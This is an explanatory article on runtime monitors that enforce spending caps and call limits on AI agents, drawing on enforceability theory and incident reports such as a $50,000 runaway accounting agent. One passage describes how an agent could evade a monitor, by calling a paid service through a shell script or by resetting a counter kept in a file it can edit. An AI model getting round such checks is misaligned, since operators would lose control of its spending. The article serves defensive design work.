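# Enforcing spending caps and call limits on AI agents before a tool call executes

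## What a spending cap asks of a monitor

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. Most of these steps cost money. The company that hosts the model charges for input and output text, and many tools, such as search services and commercial databases, charge per request or limit the number of requests per day. Organisations that run agents set limits on them, in dollars or in numbers of calls. Enforcing such a limit requires blocking any call that would exceed it before the call runs, because stopping the agent afterwards does not recover the money.

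An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, made more than 15,000 high-cost calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a post on the site of a small company that runs its own agents, adds details that it credits to the same report. The agent was reconciling ledger anomalies for a financial-services provider when it found a corrupted null value, a field with no usable content. The formatting tool it called on the record failed, but the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt added to the bill.

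The average call in that hour cost a little over $3. Somebody reviewing the calls one at a time might well have approved any of them, because $3 is not an absurd price for repairing a ledger entry. The damage came from the total, so containing it would have required a limit on total spending.

### One call, from proposal to bill

A language model only produces text. In a tool call, the model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the software around the model carries out the request. Querying a model is also a call with its own price, and a budget should count both kinds of call together.

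A monitor is a program outside the model that sees each proposed call before it runs and allows or refuses it. Suppose an agent is compiling a market summary and its model proposes a query to a paid search service. The software passes the proposal to the monitor, which checks it against its rule and what has happened so far. If the monitor refuses, the agent gets an error message and has to do something else. If it allows the call, the software sends the request, which is the issue event. The search service replies after a fraction of a second or after minutes, with a result and, ideally, the cost of the call. The arrival of that reply is the return event. The bill comes later and can differ from the cost in the reply if the provider's reporting is inaccurate.

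The monitor's whole knowledge of the run is its trace, the sequence of events it has seen so far. A short trace might read:

issue 1, return 1 ($0.10), issue 2, issue 3, return 3 ($0.10), return 2 ($0.30)

Calls 2 and 3 overlap here, and call 3 returns before call 2 even though the agent issued it later. The monitor can prevent an issue event by refusing the call, but it cannot prevent a return event, because by then the provider has done the work and the agent's owner owes the money.

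Suppose this agent has a spending cap, an upper limit on the summed cost of all its calls, of $1.00. Its calls usually cost $0.10 and never more than $0.30. The $0.30 is the call maximum, the most a given call can cost, as known before it is issued.

### Limits that look alike

People often use a call limit, which caps the number of calls regardless of cost, in place of a spending cap. In the example, a limit of ten calls allows exactly $1.00 of spending at the usual price, which matches the cap, but $3.00 at the call maximum. A limit of three calls keeps the agent under the cap, at $0.90 in the worst case, but at the usual price it stops the agent with $0.70 unspent.

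The gap between a call limit and a spending cap grows when the cost per call changes during a run. Agents commonly send the whole history of the task back to the model at every turn, so each turn costs more than the one before. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, in which the first turn costs about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50. The hundredth turn then costs as much as 500 first turns, but a call limit still counts it as one call. The article mainly covers a simulation by the security company Forcepoint, in which a poisoned source kept feeding a research agent new topics to look up. Without limits, the agent made 500 calls for a simulated $10. With a call budget, a recursion limit and an automatic stop, it made one call for $0.02. Forcepoint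 chose both the ceiling of 500 calls and the flat price of $0.02 per call for the demonstration, and at a flat price a call limit and a spending cap are equivalent. The simulation is therefore fair evidence for having some limit, but it can't help anyone choose between these two.

An alert reports that spending has crossed a threshold but does not stop the next call. Churchill argues that most teams mistake this kind of visibility for control. The accounting case supports him, because at more than $800 a minute, an engineer who takes ten minutes to read the alert and kill the agent still loses over $8,000. The response may take even longer, since security teams in most companies rarely look at billing dashboards and finance teams rarely look at how agents work, according to Forcepoint's researcher Jyotika Singh, quoted in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* The spending limits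 that model providers offer also need to be checked for whether they refuse calls or only report spending.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not spend more than $1.00 on this task", is easy to add and may help. But it is only one of the inputs that shape the model's output, and the model has no reliable record of its own spending to check against the limit. Lumenova AI (2026), a vendor in this market, treats a rule that the agent evaluates for itself as equivalent to documentation, and calls a rule a constraint only when it sits in the execution path. The accounting agent kept returning to the broken record, and stopping it with a prompt instruction would have relied on the same reasoning that kept sending it back. A monitor outside the model does not depend on that reasoning, provided that every call has to pass through the monitor.

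### How often agents overrun

The accounting case is a single secondhand anecdote. The best collection of other cases is *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher. Khan searched the public issue trackers, where users report faults and maintainers reply, of 21 open-source projects for building agents. He chose the projects from those on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, keeping any that offered a budget or token setting or had an issue with runaway cost in its title. He then searched their trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop", "runaway" and "max_turns", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each entry had to meet at least one of three criteria: it showed a loss in dollars or a multiplied token count, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes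 a broad first search that alone returned about 950 candidates for a language model to narrow down. It is not clear how that number fits with the 167.

Of the 110 entries, Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun. In another 28, a maintainer conceded that the budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline. Most of the losses are modest. The largest, about $2,150 by one user, accounts for much of the total, and a user of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reported losing $235 in four days. No loss in the catalogue approaches $50,000, but financial firms may not report theirs on GitHub.

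Khan also sorts the entries by mechanism. These counts run over all 110 entries, including the feature requests, and not over the 63 incidents.

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the text sent to the model | 13 | 7 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget control in the framework | 12 | 6 |
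| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the provider silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

The accounting agent would presumably go in the top row. The lower rows include cases that a call limit would hardly affect, such as a single call of up to 2 million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) made by a component meant to observe the agent.

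How far can one trust the sorting? A second rater, who had not seen Khan's codings, labelled the entries independently, and the paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa. This statistic takes the share of cases on which two raters agree and discounts what they would have agreed on by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on the type of case 89.4% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.837, a high value. Kappa for the mechanism was only 0.44. The raters could reliably recognise poor cost visibility (0.78) and media costs (0.65), but the boundaries between the other groups were less clear. Khan therefore calls the eight groups exploratory, and little can be concluded from the difference between 27 and 22.

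The higher figure also has a limitation. The two raters labeled entries as fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's remark or feature request. The split into 63, 28, 14 and 5 is Khan's own separate grouping, which can't be recovered from those labels alone, so the count of 63 is less reliable than the kappa printed beside it suggests. The line between a bug report and a request can also be unclear, as with an issue titled "Can we control X?", so Khan bases his strong claims on all 110 entries.

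None of this measures how common overruns are, because Khan picked projects partly for mentions of overruns in their trackers. He says explicitly that the result shows recurrence across independently built projects, not prevalence. As a check, he drew a second sample of 20 popular projects without using the cost keywords and found qualifying entries in 12 of them, though he coded that sample by himself and often from little more than a title and a first comment. He also remarks that in no catalogued case did anything stop an overrun before a user had paid for it, but people rarely open an issue about money they did not lose, so the catalogue would mostly miss overruns that were stopped in time.

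For *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026), Cognizant surveyed managers of cloud spending in the US, the UK and India. It found that 97% of the organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity. For 36%, the effect on budget or operations was material, and only 32% had a safeguard that breaks loops. Overruns seem to be common, but the 97% includes any organisation that had even one, so it doesn't show what share of agent runs go over.

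Khan, who later built and tested his own budget library, points out that a working cap limits the loss from all eight groups of mechanisms. The monitor therefore only has to add up costs and compare the total with the cap. It doesn't need to recognise a loop or tell a useful retry from a useless one.

### Two difficulties with adding up

A monitor has to allow or refuse a call before it knows what the call will cost. A model's charge depends on the length of an answer it has not yet written, and other services also report their prices late for various reasons. Suppose the agent with the $1.00 cap has spent $0.80 over eight ordinary calls and proposes a ninth. If that call costs the usual $0.10, the total is $0.90, which is within the cap. If it costs $0.30, the total is $1.10, and the overshoot, the amount by which actual spending exceeds the cap, is $0.10. The trace is the same in both cases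 when the monitor decides, so refusing will usually block a call the agent could afford, while allowing it will occasionally break the cap.

Earlier calls may also still be running when the agent proposes a new one. Suppose the agent has spent $0.70 and is waiting on two calls when it proposes a third. Adding up the return events gives $0.70, which seems to leave exactly enough for one call at its maximum price. But the two outstanding calls may add another $0.60, and the third could bring the total to $1.60. Similarly, in the entries that Khan files under delegation, several sub-agents check the same balance before any of them has recorded what it spent. Many of the accounting agent's calls probably overlapped too, although this is not in either published account. The agent averaged more than four calls a second, and calls that cost $3 each seldom finish in a quarter of a second. Making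 an agent wait for each reply before sending the next call would prevent the overlap but slow the agent down, and the monitor would still learn each call's price only after the call returned.

A call limit has neither problem. Each call adds one to the count, so the monitor can compute the new total before it decides whether to allow the call. The count goes up at the issue event, which the monitor can prevent.

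## Which limits can be enforced by watching and refusing actions

A monitor that sees only the past and can only refuse actions can enforce only some limits. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule, as firewalls and operating systems do, can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation can be identified after finitely many steps and no later step can undo it. "Never issue more than ten calls" is a safety property because the eleventh call breaks it and nothing afterwards can undo that call.

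Schneider's result does not cover tools that examine a program before it runs to learn what it might do later. A monitor of an AI agent cannot use this kind of analysis, because nobody can reliably predict which calls a language model will propose.

### Three conditions on a rule

Schneider derives his result from three conditions that follow from how these monitors work. P(σ) means that the run σ, a finite or infinite sequence of events, obeys the rule.

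The monitor sees one run at a time, so the rule has to judge each run by itself. A set S of possible runs then satisfies the rule exactly when every run in it does:

∀σ ∈ S: P(σ)

The limit "the average run costs at most $0.50" fails this condition, because whether a run that costs $0.80 is acceptable depends on what the other runs cost. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run does not contain that information.

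A violation also has to be final. If a finite stretch τ breaks the rule, then so does every run that begins with τ:

¬P(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬P(τσ)

Under the rule "at the end of the run, spending minus refunds is at most $1.00", an agent that has spent $1.20 breaks the limit if the run ends now, but a $0.30 refund would bring it back within the limit. Because the run may end before a refund arrives, the monitor has to refuse any action that would take spending minus refunds above $1.00. It therefore enforces a stricter rule, that spending minus refunds never exceeds $1.00 during the run.

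Finally, a monitor can only refuse at some definite point. Every run that breaks the rule must therefore break it after a finite number of events. With σ[..i] for the first i events of σ:

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P(σ[..i])

A monitor that can only watch and refuse actions cannot enforce the rule "The agent eventually delivers its report." An agent that works forever without delivering breaks the rule, but at every point it might still deliver at the next step. In a similar example from commerce, Schneider notes that a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

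These conditions imply that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces any looser one, so a limit of three calls enforces the $1.00 cap in the running example. Schneider warns that the stricter rule may also forbid acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses everything enforces every cap. Later authors call a monitor sound if it never lets a violation of the rule happen, and transparent if it never interferes with behaviour that obeys the rule. The limit of three calls is sound for the $1.00 cap but not transparent, because at the usual price it stops the agent far below the cap.

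### Automata for a call limit and a transfer cap

Schneider specifies enforceable rules with what he calls a security automaton, an abstract machine that reads events one at a time. It consists of

- a countable set Q of states,
- a set Q₀ of initial states, taken from Q,
- a set I of input symbols, which here are the events of the trace,
- a transition function δ, which assigns to each state and input symbol the set of states the machine may enter next.

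The automaton rejects an event if it has no transition for it. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read yet" and another for "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, which has no transition for sending a message. To enforce the rule, the monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and checks each step against it just before the program takes that step. The step goes ahead only if the automaton has a transition for it.

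For the rule "at most N calls", the state is the number of calls issued so far:

Q = {0, 1, …, N}, Q₀ = {0}

δ(n, issue) = {n + 1} if n < N, and ∅ if n = N

δ(n, return) = {n}

Suppose N = 3 and the agent's software proposes two calls at once, receives the first reply, then proposes a third call and a fourth. The monitor moves from state 0 to 1 to 2 on the first two issue events, stays in 2 on the return event, and moves to 3 on the third call. State 3 has no transition for another issue event, so the monitor refuses the fourth call. The overlap between the calls makes no difference because return events don't change the count.

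This monitor is sound because its state always equals the number of calls issued, and no state is higher than N. It is transparent because it refuses only in state N, when the agent proposes call N + 1, so it never refuses an agent that proposes at most N calls.

A cap on money works the same way if the amount is part of the proposal. Suppose the agent pays small invoices by bank transfer, and each request names a non-negative amount v. With a cap of $1.00, the state s is the sum transferred so far, counted in cents:

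Q = {0, 1, …, 100}, Q₀ = {0}

δ(s, transfer(v)) = {s + v} if s + v ≤ 100, and ∅ otherwise

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.00 | $0.30 | allow |
| $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.60 | allow |
| $0.30 | $0.60 | $0.90 | allow |
| $0.30 | $0.90 | $1.20 | refuse |
| $0.10 | $0.90 | $1.00 | allow |

The total never passes 100 cents, so the monitor is sound. It refuses a transfer only if that transfer would break the cap, so it is also transparent. Both arguments rely on v being in the request, where the monitor can read it before deciding.

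The last row of the table departs from Schneider's model, in which the monitor would have shut the agent down at the fourth transfer. Schneider also considers monitors that notify the program and let it try something else. He finds that letting monitors choose between stopping and notifying does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules, and that requiring them always to notify would shrink it, because some safety properties leave the program no acceptable way to continue. Upper limits do not have this problem, because an agent that makes no further calls stays within all of them. For the same reason, several monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules together, with one counting calls while another adds up transfers.

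The proofs also assume that the automaton sees every relevant event and that the agent cannot alter the automaton's state. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. Similarly, an agent that can run shell commands can get around a call limit by running a script that queries a paid service a hundred times. A monitor that watches only tool calls would count one call to the shell. The agent can also reset the count if it is stored in a file that the agent can edit.

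### Safety properties that no monitor can enforce

Schneider's theorem shows that every rule these monitors can enforce is a safety property, but he notes that they cannot enforce some safety properties. His example is a rule that nobody may have to wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A violation is final and happens at a definite time, so the rule meets all three conditions. But the violation results from clock ticks, which a monitor cannot refuse. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program. The distinction between events a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe becomes decisive when prices arrive late. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) refines this distinction into degrees of control.

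If the monitor can stop every event, the gap nearly closes. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analyse what they call truncation automata, which either accept the next action or halt the program. These automata can enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when

- the rule is a safety property,
- a run with no actions obeys it,
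- a computer can decide for any finite run whether the run obeys it.

The requirement that the empty run be allowed excludes only one otherwise suitable rule, the one that every run violates, even if nothing happens. No monitor can satisfy that rule. Call limits and transfer caps pass all three tests, because an agent that does nothing makes no calls and transfers no money, and a monitor can check any finite run by adding up its calls or transfers.

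### Monitors that hold calls back or change results

Besides accepting or refusing an action, a monitor could hold it back, see what the agent does next and release it later. Ligatti and colleagues model this with edit automata, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. The monitor stores the program's actions while making them appear to the program to have taken effect, then carries them out once the whole sequence proves acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way, recording the intended changes and applying them only when the transaction is complete.

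This power takes edit automata beyond safety properties. They can enforce any renewal property, provided that the empty run obeys it and a computer can check whether a finite run does. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when the run passes through infinitely many points at which the run so far obeys the rule. One example is "a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record". An edit automaton holds back all the program's actions until it writes the record, then releases them. If the program never writes the record, none of its actions take effect, so the rule is still obeyed. Edit automata still can't enforce some rules, such as "every resource the program opens, it eventually closes". A program can close every resource eventually but always open a new one before closing the last. There is then never a point at which all its resources are closed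 and the automaton can safely release the actions it holds.

An edit automaton does not help enforce a spending cap on calls whose price is unknown until they run. It would have to suppress a search query, let the agent carry on, and send the query once its cost was sure to fit the budget. But the provider determines the cost by running the query, so a suppressed query never gets a price. The agent cannot carry on either, because it needs the search result to choose its next step, so the monitor and the agent would each wait for the other. The monitor could break this deadlock only by making up a search result, and the rest of the task would then rely on invented data.

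Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their model assumes that the monitor can imitate whatever system carries out the action. A monitor cannot do this when a program sends an email and waits for a reply, because the reply exists only if the email was sent. The monitor therefore cannot check what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send the email.

*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) builds the results of actions into its model. Ligatti and Reddy's slides on the work give a two-line program that reads an input and then prints it. Edit automata cannot represent this program because its second action depends on the result of the first, and edit automata have no results. An AI agent has the same structure on a larger scale, because the text the language model receives after each call shapes the next call it proposes.

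Their alternative is the mandatory results automaton, which takes in one event at a time, either an action or a result, and puts out one event in response. Formally it is a tuple (E, Q, q₀, ∂) with a set of events E, a set of states Q, an initial state q₀ and a transition function

∂: Q × E → Q × E

A trace marks each event as going into the monitor (i) or coming out of it (o). One of the examples that Ligatti and Reddy give is a monitor that hides certain files when a program asks for a directory listing:

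ls (i), ls (o), {foo.txt, .hidden} (i), {foo.txt} (o)

The request passes through unchanged, but the monitor removes a name from the reply. In another example, when a program tries to shut down the computer, the monitor prompts the user and passes the request on only if the answer is "OK". A monitor for an agent could handle large transfers the same way.

The search query fits this scheme too. The agent proposes the query to the monitor, the monitor sends it to the provider (the issue event), the provider replies to the monitor (the return event), and the monitor passes a result to the agent. To refuse the query, the monitor answers the proposal with an error message instead of sending the query. Once the provider has replied, the monitor can still change what the agent reads, but it cannot undo the charge.

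Ligatti and Reddy place these monitors between truncation automata and edit automata. The monitors can do more than truncation automata because they can change actions and results, but less than edit automata, which can postpone a decision indefinitely. Reddy's master's thesis, *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (2009), had already shown that such monitors enforce every safety property and some other rules. However, the ability to change actions and results does not reveal a price in advance.

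Holding a call back helps when the agent can continue without the real result. For example, if the agent is placing orders and only needs to know that they have been received, the monitor can truthfully answer "queued" and release the orders once someone has confirmed them. When an agent proposes several independent calls at once, the monitor can also check the whole batch before releasing any of them, which gives it a little of the foresight of an edit automaton. It still has the prices only if the proposals include them.

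### Agents whose actions cannot be undone

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this theory to AI agents that send email, move money and call outside services. His monitor allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect, and an action that has taken effect cannot be undone. He proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when the rule is a safety property and a certain type of automaton can recognise the finite traces that have not yet broken it. This automaton has finitely many control states, a few registers for data such as names, and numerical counters. Ray also gives a version of the theorem for monitors that can run any program. For these, it is enough that a computer can decide whether a finite trace is still acceptable.

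The theorem applies only if at least one trace obeys the rule, the monitor is deterministic, and every yes-or-no fact the rule mentions reaches the monitor without error.

One half of the proof is a construction like the ones above, in which the monitor runs the automaton and blocks exactly the actions that would lead to a bad state. For the other half, suppose a monitor enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is an infinite trace x that breaks the rule, although every finite prefix of x can be extended to a trace that satisfies it. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of x one after another. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, are also the beginning of a trace that satisfies the rule. Transparency requires the monitor to allow every action on that trace, so it must allow the proposed one. The monitor therefore allows all of x, which contradicts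 the assumption that it enforces the rule.

Ray's printed version of this argument has a flaw at the end. He derives the contradiction from a "bad prefix" of x, a finite beginning whose every continuation breaks the rule, but he chose x to have none. His definition of soundness forbids only bad prefixes, so a monitor could let x through and still count as sound. The proof works if soundness means, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues, that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule.

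Ray distinguishes his monitors from edit automata using the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's monitor must allow, block or replace the payment immediately. Blocking or replacing it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm, so the monitor is not transparent. If the monitor allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money has already gone. Ray shows that randomising the decision doesn't solve the problem if the guarantee must hold with certainty.

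Caps that depend on data remain enforceable. One of Ray's examples limits the sum that an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The monitor keeps a separate counter for each pair of recipient k and day w, and it allows a transfer of v if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

With c at $1.00, suppose the agent proposes $0.60 to Alice and $0.60 to Bob on Monday. Both transfers go through because they use different counters. A second $0.60 to Alice on Monday would bring her counter to $1.20, so the monitor refuses it. On Tuesday the same transfer succeeds because the pair (Alice, Tuesday) has its own counter, which starts at zero. The monitor never has to reset a counter, and it stores counters only for pairs that have occurred. It needs to get the date from a clock that the agent can't influence.

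Spending rules of this type are easier to enforce than many other rules for agents, because a monitor can add up stated amounts without error. Enforcing another of Ray's rules, which forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, requires judging what counts as personal information. Ray tested monitors that use a language model to judge a broader question, whether an action is unsafe. In 949 test episodes, a monitor that used a small model reduced successful attacks on the agent from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

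### Checking a rule in advance, and the case of refunds

A mistake in a spending rule might leave it unable to refuse anything, so its writer may want to check for this before using it. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray turns an arbitrary two-counter program into a rule that carries out one instruction at each event and counts it as a violation if the program halts. The rule can therefore refuse something if and only if the program eventually halts, and no general method can decide whether a program halts.

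The undecidability concerns only the analysis of a rule in advance, so this result does not make the rule hard to enforce. At each event, the monitor runs one instruction and checks whether the program has ended, without having to predict whether it will end later.

Ray shows that this analysis is possible for a narrower class of rules. In this class, counters may only go up, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the request, with a fixed number. A rule about recipients may look only at the counters of the recipient named in the request. A program can then decide whether such a rule ever refuses anything, using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, although it may need exponential time.

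Two simplifications make the analysis work. Once a counter exceeds its cap, it stays above it, so the analysis can treat all values above the cap as one. For a cap of 100 cents, that leaves 102 cases, however much the agent spends. Transfers to one recipient also don't affect another recipient's counters, so the analysis can follow a single recipient who stands for all of them. The daily cap per recipient and ordinary call limits both belong to this class.

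A ledger with refunds falls outside Ray's class because a refund lowers the total. Suppose an agent with a $1.00 cap makes three transfers of $0.30 and then receives a $0.30 refund. The total falls from $0.90 to $0.60, so a fourth $0.30 transfer fits under the cap. Recording transfers and refunds in separate counters that only go up does not bring the ledger back into the class, because the monitor would have to use both counters at once to test whether transfers minus refunds stay under the cap. Ray notes that such tests can make counters that only go up as powerful as counters that can also go down.

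A ledger outside Ray's class can still be decidable. Ray's undecidability proof needs counters that can grow without limit. If the monitor keeps the total between zero and the cap, a ledger in cents with a cap of $1.00 has only 101 possible values, and a program can search through all of them. The argument about following a single recipient should also carry over, since it only requires that recipients don't affect one another. Enforcement is no harder than before, because the monitor just subtracts each refund when it arrives and checks each transfer against the current total. A developer who wants to stay within Ray's class can ignore refunds and cap gross transfers instead, but the monitor would then refuse the fourth transfer, which would bring the gross total to $1.20.

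## Why a cap cannot be enforced exactly when the price arrives after the call

A monitor can enforce a cap on bank transfers because each request includes the amount, but the price of a search query or a model call arrives only with the return event. A spending cap meets all three of Schneider's conditions in both cases, so those conditions are not enough to determine whether a monitor can enforce it.

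### Events a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) refines Schneider's theory to cover this difference. It divides events into controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable events, which it can see but not prevent. Clock ticks are only observable. An administrator's changes to users' permissions are also only observable for most programs. For an AI agent, the monitor can prevent issue events but can only observe return events.

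Their definition of enforceability needs some notation. Σ is the set of all events, and O is the set of only-observable ones. The trace universe U contains every trace that can occur at all. A deterministic program M makes the monitor's decisions. It reads the trace so far together with the next event, and accepts or rejects the result. A is the set of traces that M accepts, and trunc(A) is the set of finite traces for which M also accepts every beginning. These are the traces an agent can actually produce under the monitor. A rule P is enforceable if some M meets four conditions:

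- M halts on every trace in (trunc(A) · Σ) ∩ U. Whatever event comes next, the monitor reaches a decision.
- M accepts every trace in (trunc(A) · O) ∩ U. If the next event is only observable, the monitor has to accept it.
- cl(trunc(A)) ∩ U = P ∩ U. The monitor lets through exactly the traces that obey the rule. The operation cl adds the infinite traces whose finite beginnings all lie in trunc(A).
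- ε ∈ A. The monitor accepts the empty trace ε, so a run that has not started yet obeys the rule.

The equation contains both soundness and transparency.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the definition with two rules about time. The first forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can only observe failures and clock ticks, but it can control logins. When it sees a failure, it refuses all logins until more than three ticks have passed. The rule is enforceable because only a login can break it.

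The second rule requires a delivery within 3 time units of every request. After a request and three ticks, the trace still obeys the rule because the delivery can still come before the next tick, so a transparent monitor must let the trace through. If a fourth tick comes first, the monitor must accept it too, because it cannot stop the clock. The trace then breaks the rule, so no program M meets all four conditions. Refusing every request would prevent late deliveries, but it would also block requests that the system would have served on time.

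### The proof for a spending cap

An agent's call resembles the request in the second example, with the cost in place of the clock. Basin and colleagues do not discuss spending, so the following proof is based on their definition but is not their own.

Let the agent in the running example make one call at a time. Each call produces an issue event and then return(c), where the cost c can be any whole number of cents from 1 to 30. O contains all the return events. P is the rule that the total actual cost never exceeds 100 cents. Suppose some program M enforces P.

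1. Let τ be a trace of nine completed calls at $0.10 each. The agent has spent $0.90.
2. The trace τ, issue, return(10) has a total of exactly $1.00, so it obeys the rule. M must let it through by transparency, and must therefore also accept its beginning τ, issue.
3. The trace τ, issue, return(30) can occur as well. It extends a trace that M has let through by an only-observable event, so M must accept it.
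4. By soundness, every trace that M lets through obeys the rule. But the trace in step 3 has a total of $1.20, which is a contradiction.

More memory, more computing time or a cleverer algorithm would not help, because the proof assumes nothing about M beyond the four conditions.

Basin and colleagues' general theorem gives the same result. For universes in which a program can tell which finite traces are possible, its conditions are much like those of Ligatti and colleagues for truncation automata, but its safety condition is stricter. It requires every violating trace to have a finite beginning that no later event can repair and that does not end in an event the enforcer can observe but not prevent.

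A spending cap fails this stricter condition. The return event breaks the cap, and just before that event the run could still have stayed within the limit. The cap is still an ordinary safety property, because no later call can undo the excess. A call limit meets the stricter condition, since only an issue event can break it. Ray's daily transfer caps also meet it, because the request contains the amount.

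For a rule written as a deterministic finite automaton, a developer can check for this problem by looking for a reachable state in which an only-observable event leads to rejection. The automaton for the $1.00 cap has such a state, "90 cents spent, one call open", which has no acceptable transition for return(30). Basin and colleagues show that the check is decidable for finite automata in general, although it may take a lot of computation, and undecidable for automata with an unlimited stack.

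The proof works whenever the remaining budget covers the cheapest possible next call but not the most expensive. If every call cost exactly $0.10, the trace in step 3 could not occur, and the monitor could enforce the cap by counting calls. A better cost forecast also helps if it reliably rules out some of the possible prices. Knowing only the average or likely price doesn't help, because the more expensive trace remains possible.

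Basin and colleagues include transparency in their definition of "enforceable". *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies this kind of monitoring to data-protection rules, calls a rule enforceable if some monitor can ensure compliance at all times, and transparently enforceable if that monitor also intervenes only when the system would otherwise break the rule. By these definitions, the $1.00 cap is enforceable, for instance by a limit of three calls, but not transparently enforceable. Reserving each call's maximum price before the call also keeps soundness and gives up transparency, but it is less wasteful than the three-call limit.

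### Calls without a known maximum

Even a sound monitor that blocks some affordable calls needs a known upper limit on the cost of a call. Without one, the trace `issue, return(101)` is possible. A monitor that allows even the first call may then have to accept a charge of $1.01, so the only sound monitor refuses every call.

A sound monitor can allow a call only if the remaining budget covers the highest price that call might still have. If a call has a known maximum price of $5.00, a sound monitor for a $1.00 cap must block it, however unlikely that price is.

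### Calls that can be cut off

Could the monitor let the call start and stop it when it becomes too expensive? The two categories in Basin and colleagues' model leave no room for a monitor that adds events of its own. Khoury and Hallé distinguish four kinds of event:

| Kind of event | Monitor can prevent it | Monitor can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes |
| Suppressible | yes | no |
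| Insertable | no | yes |
| Observable | no | no |

"Controllable" has a narrower meaning in this scheme than in Basin and colleagues' work. A monitor that can send an abort message can add an event, but it can only observe the charge for work already done, not prevent it. Aborting a search query that has a single flat charge may therefore achieve nothing.

Checking the cap during a call can help when a model charges for text as it produces it. Suppose the cap is $1.00, the agent has spent $0.90, and the provider charges for the next answer in steps of $0.01. If the provider asks the monitor for permission before each step, every step is a controllable event with a known price. The monitor can allow ten steps and refuse the eleventh, so spending stops at exactly $1.00. The agent gets an incomplete answer, but the monitor hasn't refused any step that would have fit under the cap.

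If the provider reports each step only after charging for it, the abort may arrive late. For example, with a $1.00 cap and steps that cost one cent each, up to three more steps might go through before the abort takes effect. Aborting at $1.00 may then bring the total to $1.03, while aborting at $0.97 keeps spending within the cap but may cut off an answer that would have finished at $0.99. This is the original problem again, but the amount involved is a few cents instead of the price of a whole call.

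Providers do not yet offer all the features that exact enforcement would need. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, a framework for giving agents explicit budgets, note that some providers now report running token counts while a model is writing. They list two features as still missing: cancelling an answer midway while keeping the partial output, and reserving tokens with a guaranteed hard limit. Khan adds that the final usage report may never arrive when a client cancels a stream of text. The monitor's total can then be lower than the provider's bill.

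### What a check after each call guarantees

Many budget controls add up the costs reported so far and refuse further calls once the total reaches the cap. If B is the cap and S is that total, such a control allows a call when S < B.

If the agent makes one call at a time, S is below B when the last call starts, and that call adds at most m. The final total is therefore below B + m. In the running example, an agent with $0.90 recorded can make another call and may end at $1.20. In whole cents, the worst case starts at $0.99 and ends at $1.29.

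Now suppose that up to k calls can be in flight at once. When the agent issues its last call, the recorded total is again below B. All further spending comes from the calls open at that moment, of which there are at most k including the new one. So:

final total < B + k · m

The table shows what can happen if the agent has $0.90 on record and issues k calls together.

| Calls in flight (k) | Total at the usual price | Total at the call maximum | General bound |
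|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.20 | below $1.30 |
| 3 | $1.20 | $1.80 | below $1.90 |
| 10 | $1.90 | $3.90 | below $4.00 |

Without a limit on k, the number of calls in flight, there is no bound on how far spending can exceed the cap, since the agent could issue any number of calls before the first one returns. A monitor can enforce a limit on k exactly, because k increases only when the agent issues a call.

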